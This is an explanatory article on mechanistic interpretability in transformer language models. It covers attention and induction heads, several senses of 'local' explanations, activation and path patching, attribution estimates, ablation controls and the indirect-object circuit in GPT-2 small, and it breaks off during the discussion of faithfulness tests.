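# Which components cause a language model's behaviour: local explanations and long-range attention

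## How attention moves information between tokens, and what "local" can mean

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a record that the network keeps for every word. Mechanistic interpretability studies what those layers compute. Typically, researchers explain a behaviour by identifying a few parts of the network and reporting that changing them changed the output. They might conclude, for instance, that five of a model's 144 attention heads let it repeat a name.

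An explanation of that kind can miss causes because many more parts may contribute than the few it names, or because the causes may be much further back in the text than the researcher looked. People often treat "few" and "near" as one property, partly because the word "local" covers both. Telling them apart requires knowing how a transformer carries information from one token to another.

### The parts of a transformer

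The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. For each token's position in the sequence, it keeps a separate vector, a list of numbers with several hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream and treated it as the channel that connects all the layers.

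Since layers only ever add to the stream, its content at any point is a plain sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $\text{pos}(i)$ encodes its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ has added at that position so far. Many newer models drop the $\text{pos}(i)$ term and encode position elsewhere. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

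After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. The step from stream to logits is linear apart from a normalisation, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each logit as a sum with one term for every component.

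Each layer of a standard transformer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and a set of attention heads. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the stream at a single position and adds the result back at that position, with no access to any other. *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory on the consequence that only attention moves information from one token position to another. Some hybrid models are an exception because they replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence. In an ordinary transformer, though, if the sixth word of a prompt affects what the model predicts after the fourteenth, at least one attention head carried information forward.

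### What a head computes

Consider one head at position $i$. It multiplies the stream at $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, and it multiplies the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two other matrices to get a key and a value. Each pair of query and key yields a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. Softmax over $j$ converts the scores at position $i$ into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ a weighted mixture of the values:

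$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It prevents each position from receiving information from later positions, including the one that holds the token the model has to predict.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head reads, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from them. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this division as "where" versus "what". Researchers can study the two halves separately by running the model twice, recording every attention pattern in the first run and holding those patterns fixed in the second. In a model with attention but no MLP layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them far easier to analyse.

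The softmax divides a fixed total of attention weight among all the readable positions. If a prompt has fourteen tokens, and a head at the last one gives a score of 5 to a single token and 0 to the other thirteen, the favoured token gets $e^5/(e^5+13)$, or about 92 percent of the weight. Among 10,000 other tokens that score 0, the same token with the same score gets about 1.5 percent. The formula itself does not penalise distance, but many models rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, which lets a trained head favour near tokens over far ones.

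The weights have to sum to one even when no earlier token is useful. In that case a head puts most of its weight on a sink, a token that contributes almost nothing and is typically the first in the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their attention in passages from novels, and found 60 percent of it on sinks.

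### A name carried through two layers

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts that the next word is "Sally". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the first "Aunt" is token 5, "Sally" is token 6 and the second "Aunt" is token 14. The model makes its prediction from the stream at position 14, which before the first layer holds only the code for "Aunt" and perhaps its position. A model without attention could only guess a name that often follows "Aunt".

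Elhage and colleagues worked out how a model with only two layers of attention solves this kind of problem. The first layer contains a previous-token head, whose QK circuit gives a high score to the position one step back, whatever token is there. At position 6, this head reads "Aunt" from position 5 and adds information about it to the stream, along different directions from the ones that encode "Sally". Position 6 now encodes both its own token, "Sally", and the token before it, "Aunt". The head does the same at every other position. For example, it copies information about the comma into position 14, though that doesn't help with this problem.

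The second layer contains an induction head. Its query at position 14 comes from the token "Aunt". Its keys come from the first layer's output, so the key at position 6 encodes that the previous token was "Aunt". The query matches this key, so position 6 gets most of the attention weight. The OV circuit then copies "Sally" into position 14, which raises the logit for "Sally". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of the earlier head changes the keys of the later one. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries (Q-composition) or the values that it copies (V-composition).

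Kamath and colleagues found both steps in Haiku, which is much larger than a two-layer model. The heads that read "Sally" from the final position also respond to the fact that it is a name, and more specifically the name of an aunt or uncle.

In the two-layer account, no head at position 14 needs to attend to the first "Aunt". That token still matters, because without it the key at position 6 would not match. Its influence moves one position to position 6, then eight more to position 14 when a head there attends to position 6. Position 6 is a relay, an intermediate token position that collects information from earlier tokens and passes it on. Some models contain sliding-window layers, which set attention weights outside a fixed window to zero. Through relays, thirty such layers with a window of 1,000 tokens could still carry information across nearly 30,000 tokens.

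The number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth. If we hold attention patterns fixed and leave out MLP layers, a signal either skips each layer or passes through one of its $H$ heads, which gives $(1+H)^L$ routes through $L$ layers. For 32 layers of 32 heads, the total is about $4 \times 10^{48}$, not counting the different tokens each route could visit. This is too many to list, so every practical method has to select or aggregate routes.

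### Four meanings of "local"

Interpretability researchers call an explanation or a mechanism local in at least four senses:

- Few components: a small share of the network's parts produces the behaviour.
- Nearby tokens: the tokens that matter are close to the position where the model makes its prediction.
- Adjacent layers: each component takes its input mainly from the layer or two just below.
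- One prompt: the explanation holds for a single input, and perhaps for no other.

None of these implies another, and the difference is clearest between the first two. The sum in the attention formula runs over every earlier position, so one head can link two tokens at opposite ends of a long document in a single step. Trained models do this. Oskin planted a short code in a document of 128,000 tokens and then asked for it by name. Attention went directly to the code, peaking at layer 15 of Mistral-7B's 32. In ordinary prose, the heads whose attention to distant tokens best predicts the model's next token are also few. Oskin selected sixteen of them on each half of a set of novels, and thirteen were the same both times, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin did not check whether those thirteen also attend to the planted code. Heads that retrieve information in this way, called retrieval heads, have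 been studied separately. If a handful of heads carries the distant information, the behaviour depends on few components but on tokens far back in the text.

The opposite case is a short-range behaviour with many parts. In Oskin's measurements, about half of the attention, excluding sinks, falls on the current token or the 64 before it, and no small group of heads accounts for it. Of the 1,024 heads, 214 give their largest share of attention to the previous token, and another 208 give it to the band from 17 to 64 tokens back. The median head gives its top category only 23 percent of its non-sink attention, so most heads spread their attention over several kinds of target. Oskin removed no heads, so these figures describe where attention goes rather than what depends on it.

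In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) intervened on a much smaller model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the stream and produces one direction of output. They found that a single piece of the query matrix supports attention to recent tokens in most heads of one layer. When they ablated it (removed its contribution), attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Whether a behaviour involves "few components" therefore depends on what counts as a component. In this model, previous-token attention involves most of the heads in a layer, but chiefly one pair of weight pieces, a query piece and a key piece.

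Even when "local" refers to nearby tokens, it can describe either where attention goes or where effects go. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured both in models that solve grid puzzles and interpret 3D scenes. To measure effects, they disturbed a model's internal state at one site and computed what share of the resulting change stayed near that site. In the main encoder of the 3D-scene model, attention favoured nearby objects more than chance would predict, but the effects of the interventions were no more concentrated nearby than chance would predict. These are not language models, but the same gap could arise in any network where later layers pass on information that earlier layers collected.

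Distance can also be measured in layers. A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 10 can directly read what a head in layer 2 added. Wang looked for such links in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 heads, by comparing the directions in which each head adds to the stream with the directions that later heads read. The median distance between strongly linked heads was five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. The weights make these links possible, but the model may not use them on a given prompt.

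Wang then fixed the outputs of one group of 30 linked heads at their average values. This destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from a repeated sequence of random tokens, while doing the same to random groups of equal size destroyed a median of 1.9 percent. The group includes the five induction heads that researchers identify by their behaviour, which alone accounted for 60.8 percent. So the mechanism behind "Aunt Sally" spans much of GPT-2's depth and includes more heads than the five best-known ones.

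The one-prompt sense is the oldest in the wider literature on explaining machine learning. Ferrando and colleagues note that a "local explanation" in that literature is an account of one particular prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Circuit Tracing*. For each prompt, they build a "local replacement model", which substitutes more readable units for the MLP layers and adds corrections so that its output matches the original model's exactly. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate away from it.

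An explanation can be local in this sense and also include few components. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced how three models complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In GPT-2 small, the average trace had 85 nodes and 154 connections. But the traces clustered by prompt format. They depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on finer changes of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. A short list of components for one format may therefore be wrong for another.

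### From an intervention to an explanation

To find which components explain a behaviour, such as continuing "Aunt" with "Sally", researchers usually remove a component, or replace its activation with the value it takes on a different prompt (activation patching), and measure how much the probability of "Sally" falls. They repeat this for many components and conclude that the ones with the largest effects explain the behaviour.

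The argument from the measurements to that conclusion relies on four premises. Premises 1 and 2 are about how many causes there are and how to count them, and premises 3 and 4 are about where in the text those causes act.

1. A few components carry most of the effect. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, describe this as a prerequisite for circuit analysis, the search for a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. "Small" is relative. By their count, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million connections on a prompt of 100 tokens, so a tenth of a percent of them is still 5,000.

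2. Intervening on one component measures that component's own contribution. The additive residual stream makes this a natural thing to assume. If a logit is a sum with one term per component, then removing a component looks like deleting one term and leaving the others as they were.

3. The researcher can assign the effect without tracking token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found this assumption in the common automatic methods for finding circuits, which count a component as part of the circuit at every position or at none. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the previous-token head would get one score for the whole sentence, although the step that matters happens at position 6.

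4. The researcher can take the attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the pattern at the values it has on the prompt they are studying and then trace what flows through it. As they acknowledge, their graphs show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For "Aunt Sally", an explanation of this type starts from the fact that position 14 reads position 6.

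## Measuring whether a component mediates a behaviour

When changing one word of a prompt changes a model's prediction, the effect must have passed through the network's components. Researchers can then ask how much of it passed through a particular component, such as a single attention head. A similar question arose earlier in medicine. A drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways, and statisticians use causal mediation analysis to work out how much of the benefit comes through blood pressure. The drug is the treatment, strokes are the outcome and blood pressure is the mediator.

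In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the outcome is a number calculated from the model's output, and the mediator is a component. Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), reports that Vig's team scored individual neurons and attention heads by how much of the effect of an input change each one passed on, and found groups of neurons involved in gender bias. The method suits networks better than patients because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt any number of times and set any internal value exactly.

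### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write $m(x)$ for the outcome on prompt $x$, and $z(x)$ for the value that the mediator takes on that prompt. Let $m(x, z)$ be the outcome when the prompt is $x$ but the researcher sets the mediator to $z$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define three effects of changing the prompt from $x$ to $x'$:

- Total effect: $m(x') - m(x)$
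- Direct effect: $m(x', z(x)) - m(x)$
- Indirect effect: $m(x, z(x')) - m(x)$

The total effect is the difference in outcome between an ordinary run on the old prompt and one on the new prompt. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but holds the mediator at its old value, so any change in the outcome must have bypassed the mediator. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the old prompt but sets the mediator to the value it takes on the new prompt. "Direct" only means "not through this mediator", so a direct effect may still pass through hundreds of other components.

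The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if the mediator and the rest of the network contribute independently. If they interact, the sum can be higher or lower than the total effect.

A component is a complete mediator when its indirect effect equals the total effect, and such components are easy to find. Mueller and colleagues point out that everything in the model has to pass through the output of each full layer, so copying that whole output from another run reproduces that run's answer exactly. Every full layer is therefore a complete mediator of every behaviour, which doesn't explain any of them. A high indirect effect shows that a component carries the relevant information, but most of the component may be irrelevant to the behaviour.

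### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching measures a component's indirect effect by copying its activation from one run into another. We can illustrate this with the "Aunt Sally" prompt and invented numbers.

The researcher first chooses a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The corrupted prompt replaces the first "Aunt" with "Cousin". Sally is now a cousin, so a name other than "Sally" should follow the second "Aunt". Both prompts have 14 tokens and differ only at position 5, so every other position in one run has an exact counterpart in the other.

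Next comes the metric. A common choice is a logit difference, here the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of "Mary", a plausible aunt's name that appears in neither prompt. Then the researcher picks a component and a position, such as the previous-token head at position 6, which copies information about the word before "Sally". Three runs follow:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output at position 6. The logit difference is 4.0, so the model considers "Sally" about 55 times as likely as "Mary".
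2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is 0.5, and "Sally" is only 1.6 times as likely.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at position 6 with the saved one. Everything after that point runs as usual. The logit difference is now 2.6.

The patch has recovered this share of the gap between the two prompts:

$$\frac{2.6 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.1}{3.5} = 60\%$$

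The text still contains "Cousin", but position 6 now encodes that "Aunt" came before "Sally", so the induction head at position 14 finds a match there and copies "Sally". The other 40 percent of the gap must depend on other components, or on this head at other positions.

Copying a clean value into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether the clean value is enough to restore the answer. In noising, the researcher copies the corrupted value into the clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls from 4.0, which tests whether the answer depends on the clean value. If the difference falls to 3.0, noising has removed 29 percent of the gap. The percentages for denoising and noising often differ, because other components may compensate for a corrupted one or may be needed for a restored one to work.

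One reason to use logits rather than probabilities is that a logit difference, like a single logit, is a sum of contributions from the components. The difference also cancels out anything that raises both names equally. Another reason is that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If the choice is between only two tokens, adding 1.65 to the logit difference can move the favoured one from 50 to 84 percent, or from 95 to 99 percent. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would consider the second change trivial. However, the logit difference ignores every other token. "Sally" can pull ahead of "Mary" while the model's top prediction becomes "Bob", so accuracy is worth reporting as well.

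Prompts should be chosen as carefully as the metric. To find heads that carry an abstract rule, Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used a design from earlier work by Yang and colleagues. Each prompt contains several lines of three arbitrary words, all following the pattern ABA or all following ABB, and the model has to finish the last line. For example, an ABA prompt might contain "cat dog cat" followed by "sun pen", where the answer is "sun". Swapping the first two words of each line gives "dog cat cat" followed by "pen sun", which changes the rule to ABB but keeps the answer "sun".

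We can then patch a head from the first prompt into the second. If the head carries the rule ABA, it should push the model towards "pen", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. A head that carries only the word "sun" cannot produce this result. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, Wessel measured how much patching each head raised the logit of the "pen"-type answer relative to the original answer. With ten example lines, the five highest average scores were 9.0, 3.7, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.5, so the effect was concentrated in a few heads.

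Before averaging, Wessel dropped pairs that the model got wrong. There is little point in looking for the cause of a correct answer that the model never gave. The results therefore apply only to pairs that the model got right. With one example line, Gemma completes the ABA pattern correctly only 17 percent of the time, so those scores describe a minority of prompts.

### Probes, ablation and patching answer different questions

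Patching is slower than inspecting a model's activations or attention weights, so researchers often inspect these first. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. If a probe can tell from position 6 that Sally is an aunt, the activations there contain that information, but the model may never use it. Mueller and colleagues add that a probe may rely on another property that correlates with the intended one. Similarly, attention weights show where a head reads, but a head can put nearly all its weight on one token and copy almost nothing from it, as happens with attention sinks.

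A researcher has to intervene on a component to find out whether it matters. The crudest intervention is ablation, which Geiger and colleagues compare to studies in which neuroscientists damage part of an animal's brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. The researcher has to replace the ablated component with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

Setting a component's output to zero is often not a neutral change. If a head's output in some direction varies between 9 and 11 and averages 10, later layers developed with that 10 always present, so removing it may break the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Replacing the output with its average removes only the part that varies from prompt to prompt. But if a component is normally either off (0) or on (10), the average of 5 is a value the model never encounters. Resample ablation avoids this by using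 the component's value on another prompt chosen at random, and repeating the test with many such prompts. Some researchers add random noise instead.

| Method | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Predicts a property from activations | Is the information present here? |
| Attention weights | Reads off where a head attends | Which positions could the head be copying from? |
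| Zero ablation | Sets the output to zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Sets the output to its average | Does the prompt-specific part of the output matter? |
| Resample ablation | Uses the output from a random prompt | Does the behaviour survive an ordinary but unrelated output? |
| Denoising | Copies a clean value into the corrupted run | Is the clean value enough to restore the answer? |
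| Noising | Copies a corrupted value into the clean run | Does the answer depend on the clean value? |

Patching between matched prompts is the most specific of these tests. It finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the "Aunt Sally" pair, some components presumably detect that a name should come next. They do the same thing in both runs, so they score zero when patched, even though the model could not finish the sentence without them. Wessel acknowledges this limitation and suggests that early heads that support both rules may be missing from the results for this reason. Ablation can find such components, but Geiger and colleagues note that it shows only whether a model uses a concept, not how.

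A list of the components that explain a behaviour is therefore incomplete without the comparison being explained. For example, the previous-token head explains why the model outputs "Sally" after "Aunt Sally" rather than after "Cousin Sally", but different components explain why it outputs a name at all.

### Testing a single connection

Patching the previous-token head shows that its output matters, but not which later components use it. Path patching tests one connection at a time, between a sender and a receiver. Here the sender is the previous-token head and the receiver is the key that the induction head computes at position 6.

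The researcher runs the corrupted prompt with the sender's clean output inserted, holding other components at their corrupted values so that they cannot pass the change along, and records the resulting key in the receiver, an induction head. In a second corrupted run, the researcher inserts only the recorded key and leaves the sender unpatched. Any improvement must have travelled along this one connection and then through whatever comes after the receiver. If the logit difference reaches 2.4, then 1.9 of the sender's total effect of 2.1, or about 90 percent, passes through the induction head's key.

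Geiger and colleagues note that simpler versions of path patching hold nothing fixed. The recorded value then includes any influence that reached the receiver through components in between. In a deep model, dozens of layers may separate the sender from the receiver, so the researcher would be treating the combined effect of many routes as a single connection.

Testing every connection separately takes many runs. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections if the receiver's query, key and value count separately, without counting MLP layers or separate positions. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) counts over 79,000 connections in Gemma 2-2B. Testing each of Gemma's connections on 200 prompt pairs would take about 16 million patched runs.

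### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces all these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient of the metric, which gives the rate at which $m$ changes as each entry of an activation changes:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

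A patch's effect can be estimated by multiplying how far it would move the component's activation by how sensitive the metric is to a small change in that activation. This sensitivity is a gradient, and one backward pass computes it for every component. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effects of all the patches for a prompt pair. The same method works for connections between components.

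The estimate treats the metric as linear between the two activations. This goes badly wrong for attention because of the softmax. Suppose a head can read only two tokens and scores one 7 points higher than the other. That token gets a weight of $a = 0.999$, and the weight changes with the score gap at a rate of $a(1-a)$, or about 0.0009. If a patch changes the query so that the gap goes from 7 to −2, the true weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The gradient predicts a drop of $9 \times 0.0009$, or 0.008, which is about a hundred times too small. The attention is saturated at the starting point, where small changes to the score barely affect the weight, so the gradient there underestimates the effect of a large change.

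Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2024 with a corrected method, AtP*. When a patch changes a query or a key, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate the later effects. It also corrects for components whose effects along different routes cancel out in the gradient.

An alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from one activation to the other. In the two-token example, averaging it at nine evenly spaced points correctly predicts a drop of 0.88. Geiger and colleagues show that, with enough points, the scores for all the neurons in a vector add up exactly to the effect of patching that vector. They also note that patching the vector directly is a more efficient way to get this total.

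Because the estimates can be wrong, researchers should check the highest-scoring components by actually patching them. This check finds components with inflated scores but misses those that score far too low because of saturation. The missed components are the more serious errors when the claim is that only a few components matter.

### Layers, heads, neurons or features

All of these methods need a list of components to test, and researchers can divide the network into components in several ways. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 48 layers, 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 MLP neurons. Mueller and colleagues argue that the choice between these units largely determines what a study can find.

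Layers are quick to test, but each one does so many things that the result explains little. Attention heads are few enough to test one by one and are the natural choice for studying how information moves between tokens, but most of them have several functions. Neurons are smaller units, but a behaviour may depend on a group of them, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional neuron.

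A concept may correspond to a direction in activation space that combines small contributions from many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers often get a finite list by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Features are usually easier to interpret than heads or neurons, but they belong to the second network, which reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. A researcher can also search for a subspace, a set of directions that together encode a variable such as "who receives the gift". This requires a hypothesis about the variable beforehand, and the search can return a subspace that controls the output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

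The choice of unit also affects whether a behaviour seems to have few causes, as it did with the weight pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. This is a tiny share of the neurons in a model that has hundreds of thousands. But if those 100 neurons were spread over 20 layers, a study of whole MLP layers would also be correct to report that much of the network is involved.

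Arora and colleagues also found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, which challenges the usual argument for using features. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity), but in late 2026 many people argued that they had given up too early.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can only push the stream along that vector or directly against it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes towards "John" in two unrelated settings: when the prompt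 is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7 percent have two related jobs, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds.

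The number of neurons that researchers can interpret clearly depends on more than the network. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the same model's neurons. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but part of the difference may come from what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda's other worry matters more for causal claims. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a neuron with an obvious meaning might play a different part when it fires together with another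 one.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has stronger causal evidence. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model at every step raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. So on ordinary text, the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of its neurons at any one moment, and these neurons change from one passage to the next. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small rise could hide a large failure on a rare behaviour.

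Even if a neuron is readable, a researcher still has to patch it to test whether it mediates a behaviour. Patching a few neurons may not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

### Controls

Patching values from one run into the middle of another can by itself change the output. In one experiment, Wessel patched the heads' activations from a prompt with ten example lines into a prompt with only one. On the ABA rule, patching the supposed circuit raised Gemma's accuracy from 16.5 to 87.5 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 59.5 to 94.5 percent. As a control, patching the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit lowered Gemma's accuracy to 9 percent but raised Llama's to 66.5 percent. The circuit's effect is real, but the random heads are a better baseline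 for measuring it than the unpatched model.

The control heads should match the circuit's heads in layer as well as number. Wessel drew them from the whole network, but the leading rule and retrieval heads in Gemma are all in the last 14 of its 26 layers. Nearly half of a random sample would come from the first 12 layers, where heads have had little chance to gather information about the rule, so they are too weak a control. Drawing other heads from the same layers as the circuit would be a stricter test, showing whether the circuit's particular heads matter or any late heads would have the same effect.

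Another control changes the donor, the prompt that supplies the activations. If a donor on an unrelated subject works as well as the matched one, the patch is not transferring what the researcher thinks it is. Wessel's most convincing test uses donors that follow opposite rules. The receiving prompt contains only two words and no examples, so it favours neither rule. Patching 16 heads from an ABA donor raised the share of ABA answers from 1 to 56 percent, and patching from an ABB donor raised the share of ABB answers from 7.5 to 72.5 percent. The receiving prompt was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the donors.

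Wessel tested whether the patched heads were simply carrying the answer word by patching only the retrieval heads, which fetch the word at the end. This reached 17.5 percent on ABA, far below the full set, and 42.5 percent on ABB, so carrying the answer may account for more of the effect on ABB. Wessel also patched only the heads that encode the rule, using donors with the same rule but entirely different words. In Llama these donors worked about as well as the matched ones. In Gemma they produced 23 percent ABA answers, compared with 31 percent for the matched donors, which suggests that Gemma's rule heads also carry some information about the particular words.

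Studies test so many components that some can also appear to matter by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and if none of them mattered, about 51 would still pass a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate. Wessel guarded against this by randomly flipping the signs of the scores 5,000 times and recording the highest average of any head each time. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95 percent of those maxima. Measuring the chosen heads again on new prompts also helps, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours heads that scored high by chance.

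The new prompts should vary in form. Sun scored every connection in Gemma 2-2B by how much ablating it changed the model's performance on addition, separately for 64 combinations of digit lengths. The rankings fell into roughly five groups. The ranking for problems with a longer first number differed from the ranking for problems with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Averaging over all 64 combinations would have produced a single list of important connections and hidden that the model adds in more than one way.

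## Small circuits and how well they account for a behaviour

Premise 1 of the argument is that a few components produce most of an effect. The best-known evidence comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model completes one type of sentence using a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

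The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One way to get the answer is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice and choose the one left. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time.

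To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. They looked for heads at the final token, "to", that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect what those heads read, and so on back to the names. In each test they replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Writes to | Reads from | Function |
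|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 2 | Second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name into the prediction |
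| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers fail |

The table counts only the heads that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, so it adds up to 23.

Several experiments support these descriptions. On average, the name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy whichever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the encodings of many names through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

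The duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that implied a different position for it, the logit difference fell almost as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8 percent of that effect. So the name movers avoid "John" largely because of where it first appeared. The induction heads therefore have a different function here than in "Aunt Sally", where they copy the name itself.

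Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1 percent of the model, but that figure counts each head separately at every token position. The circuit's 26 heads are 18 percent of the model's heads. They also depend on the MLP layers, which the researchers left intact. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

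### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Here $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is the average when every head outside the circuit $C$ is fixed at its mean output on sentences with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The IOI circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56.

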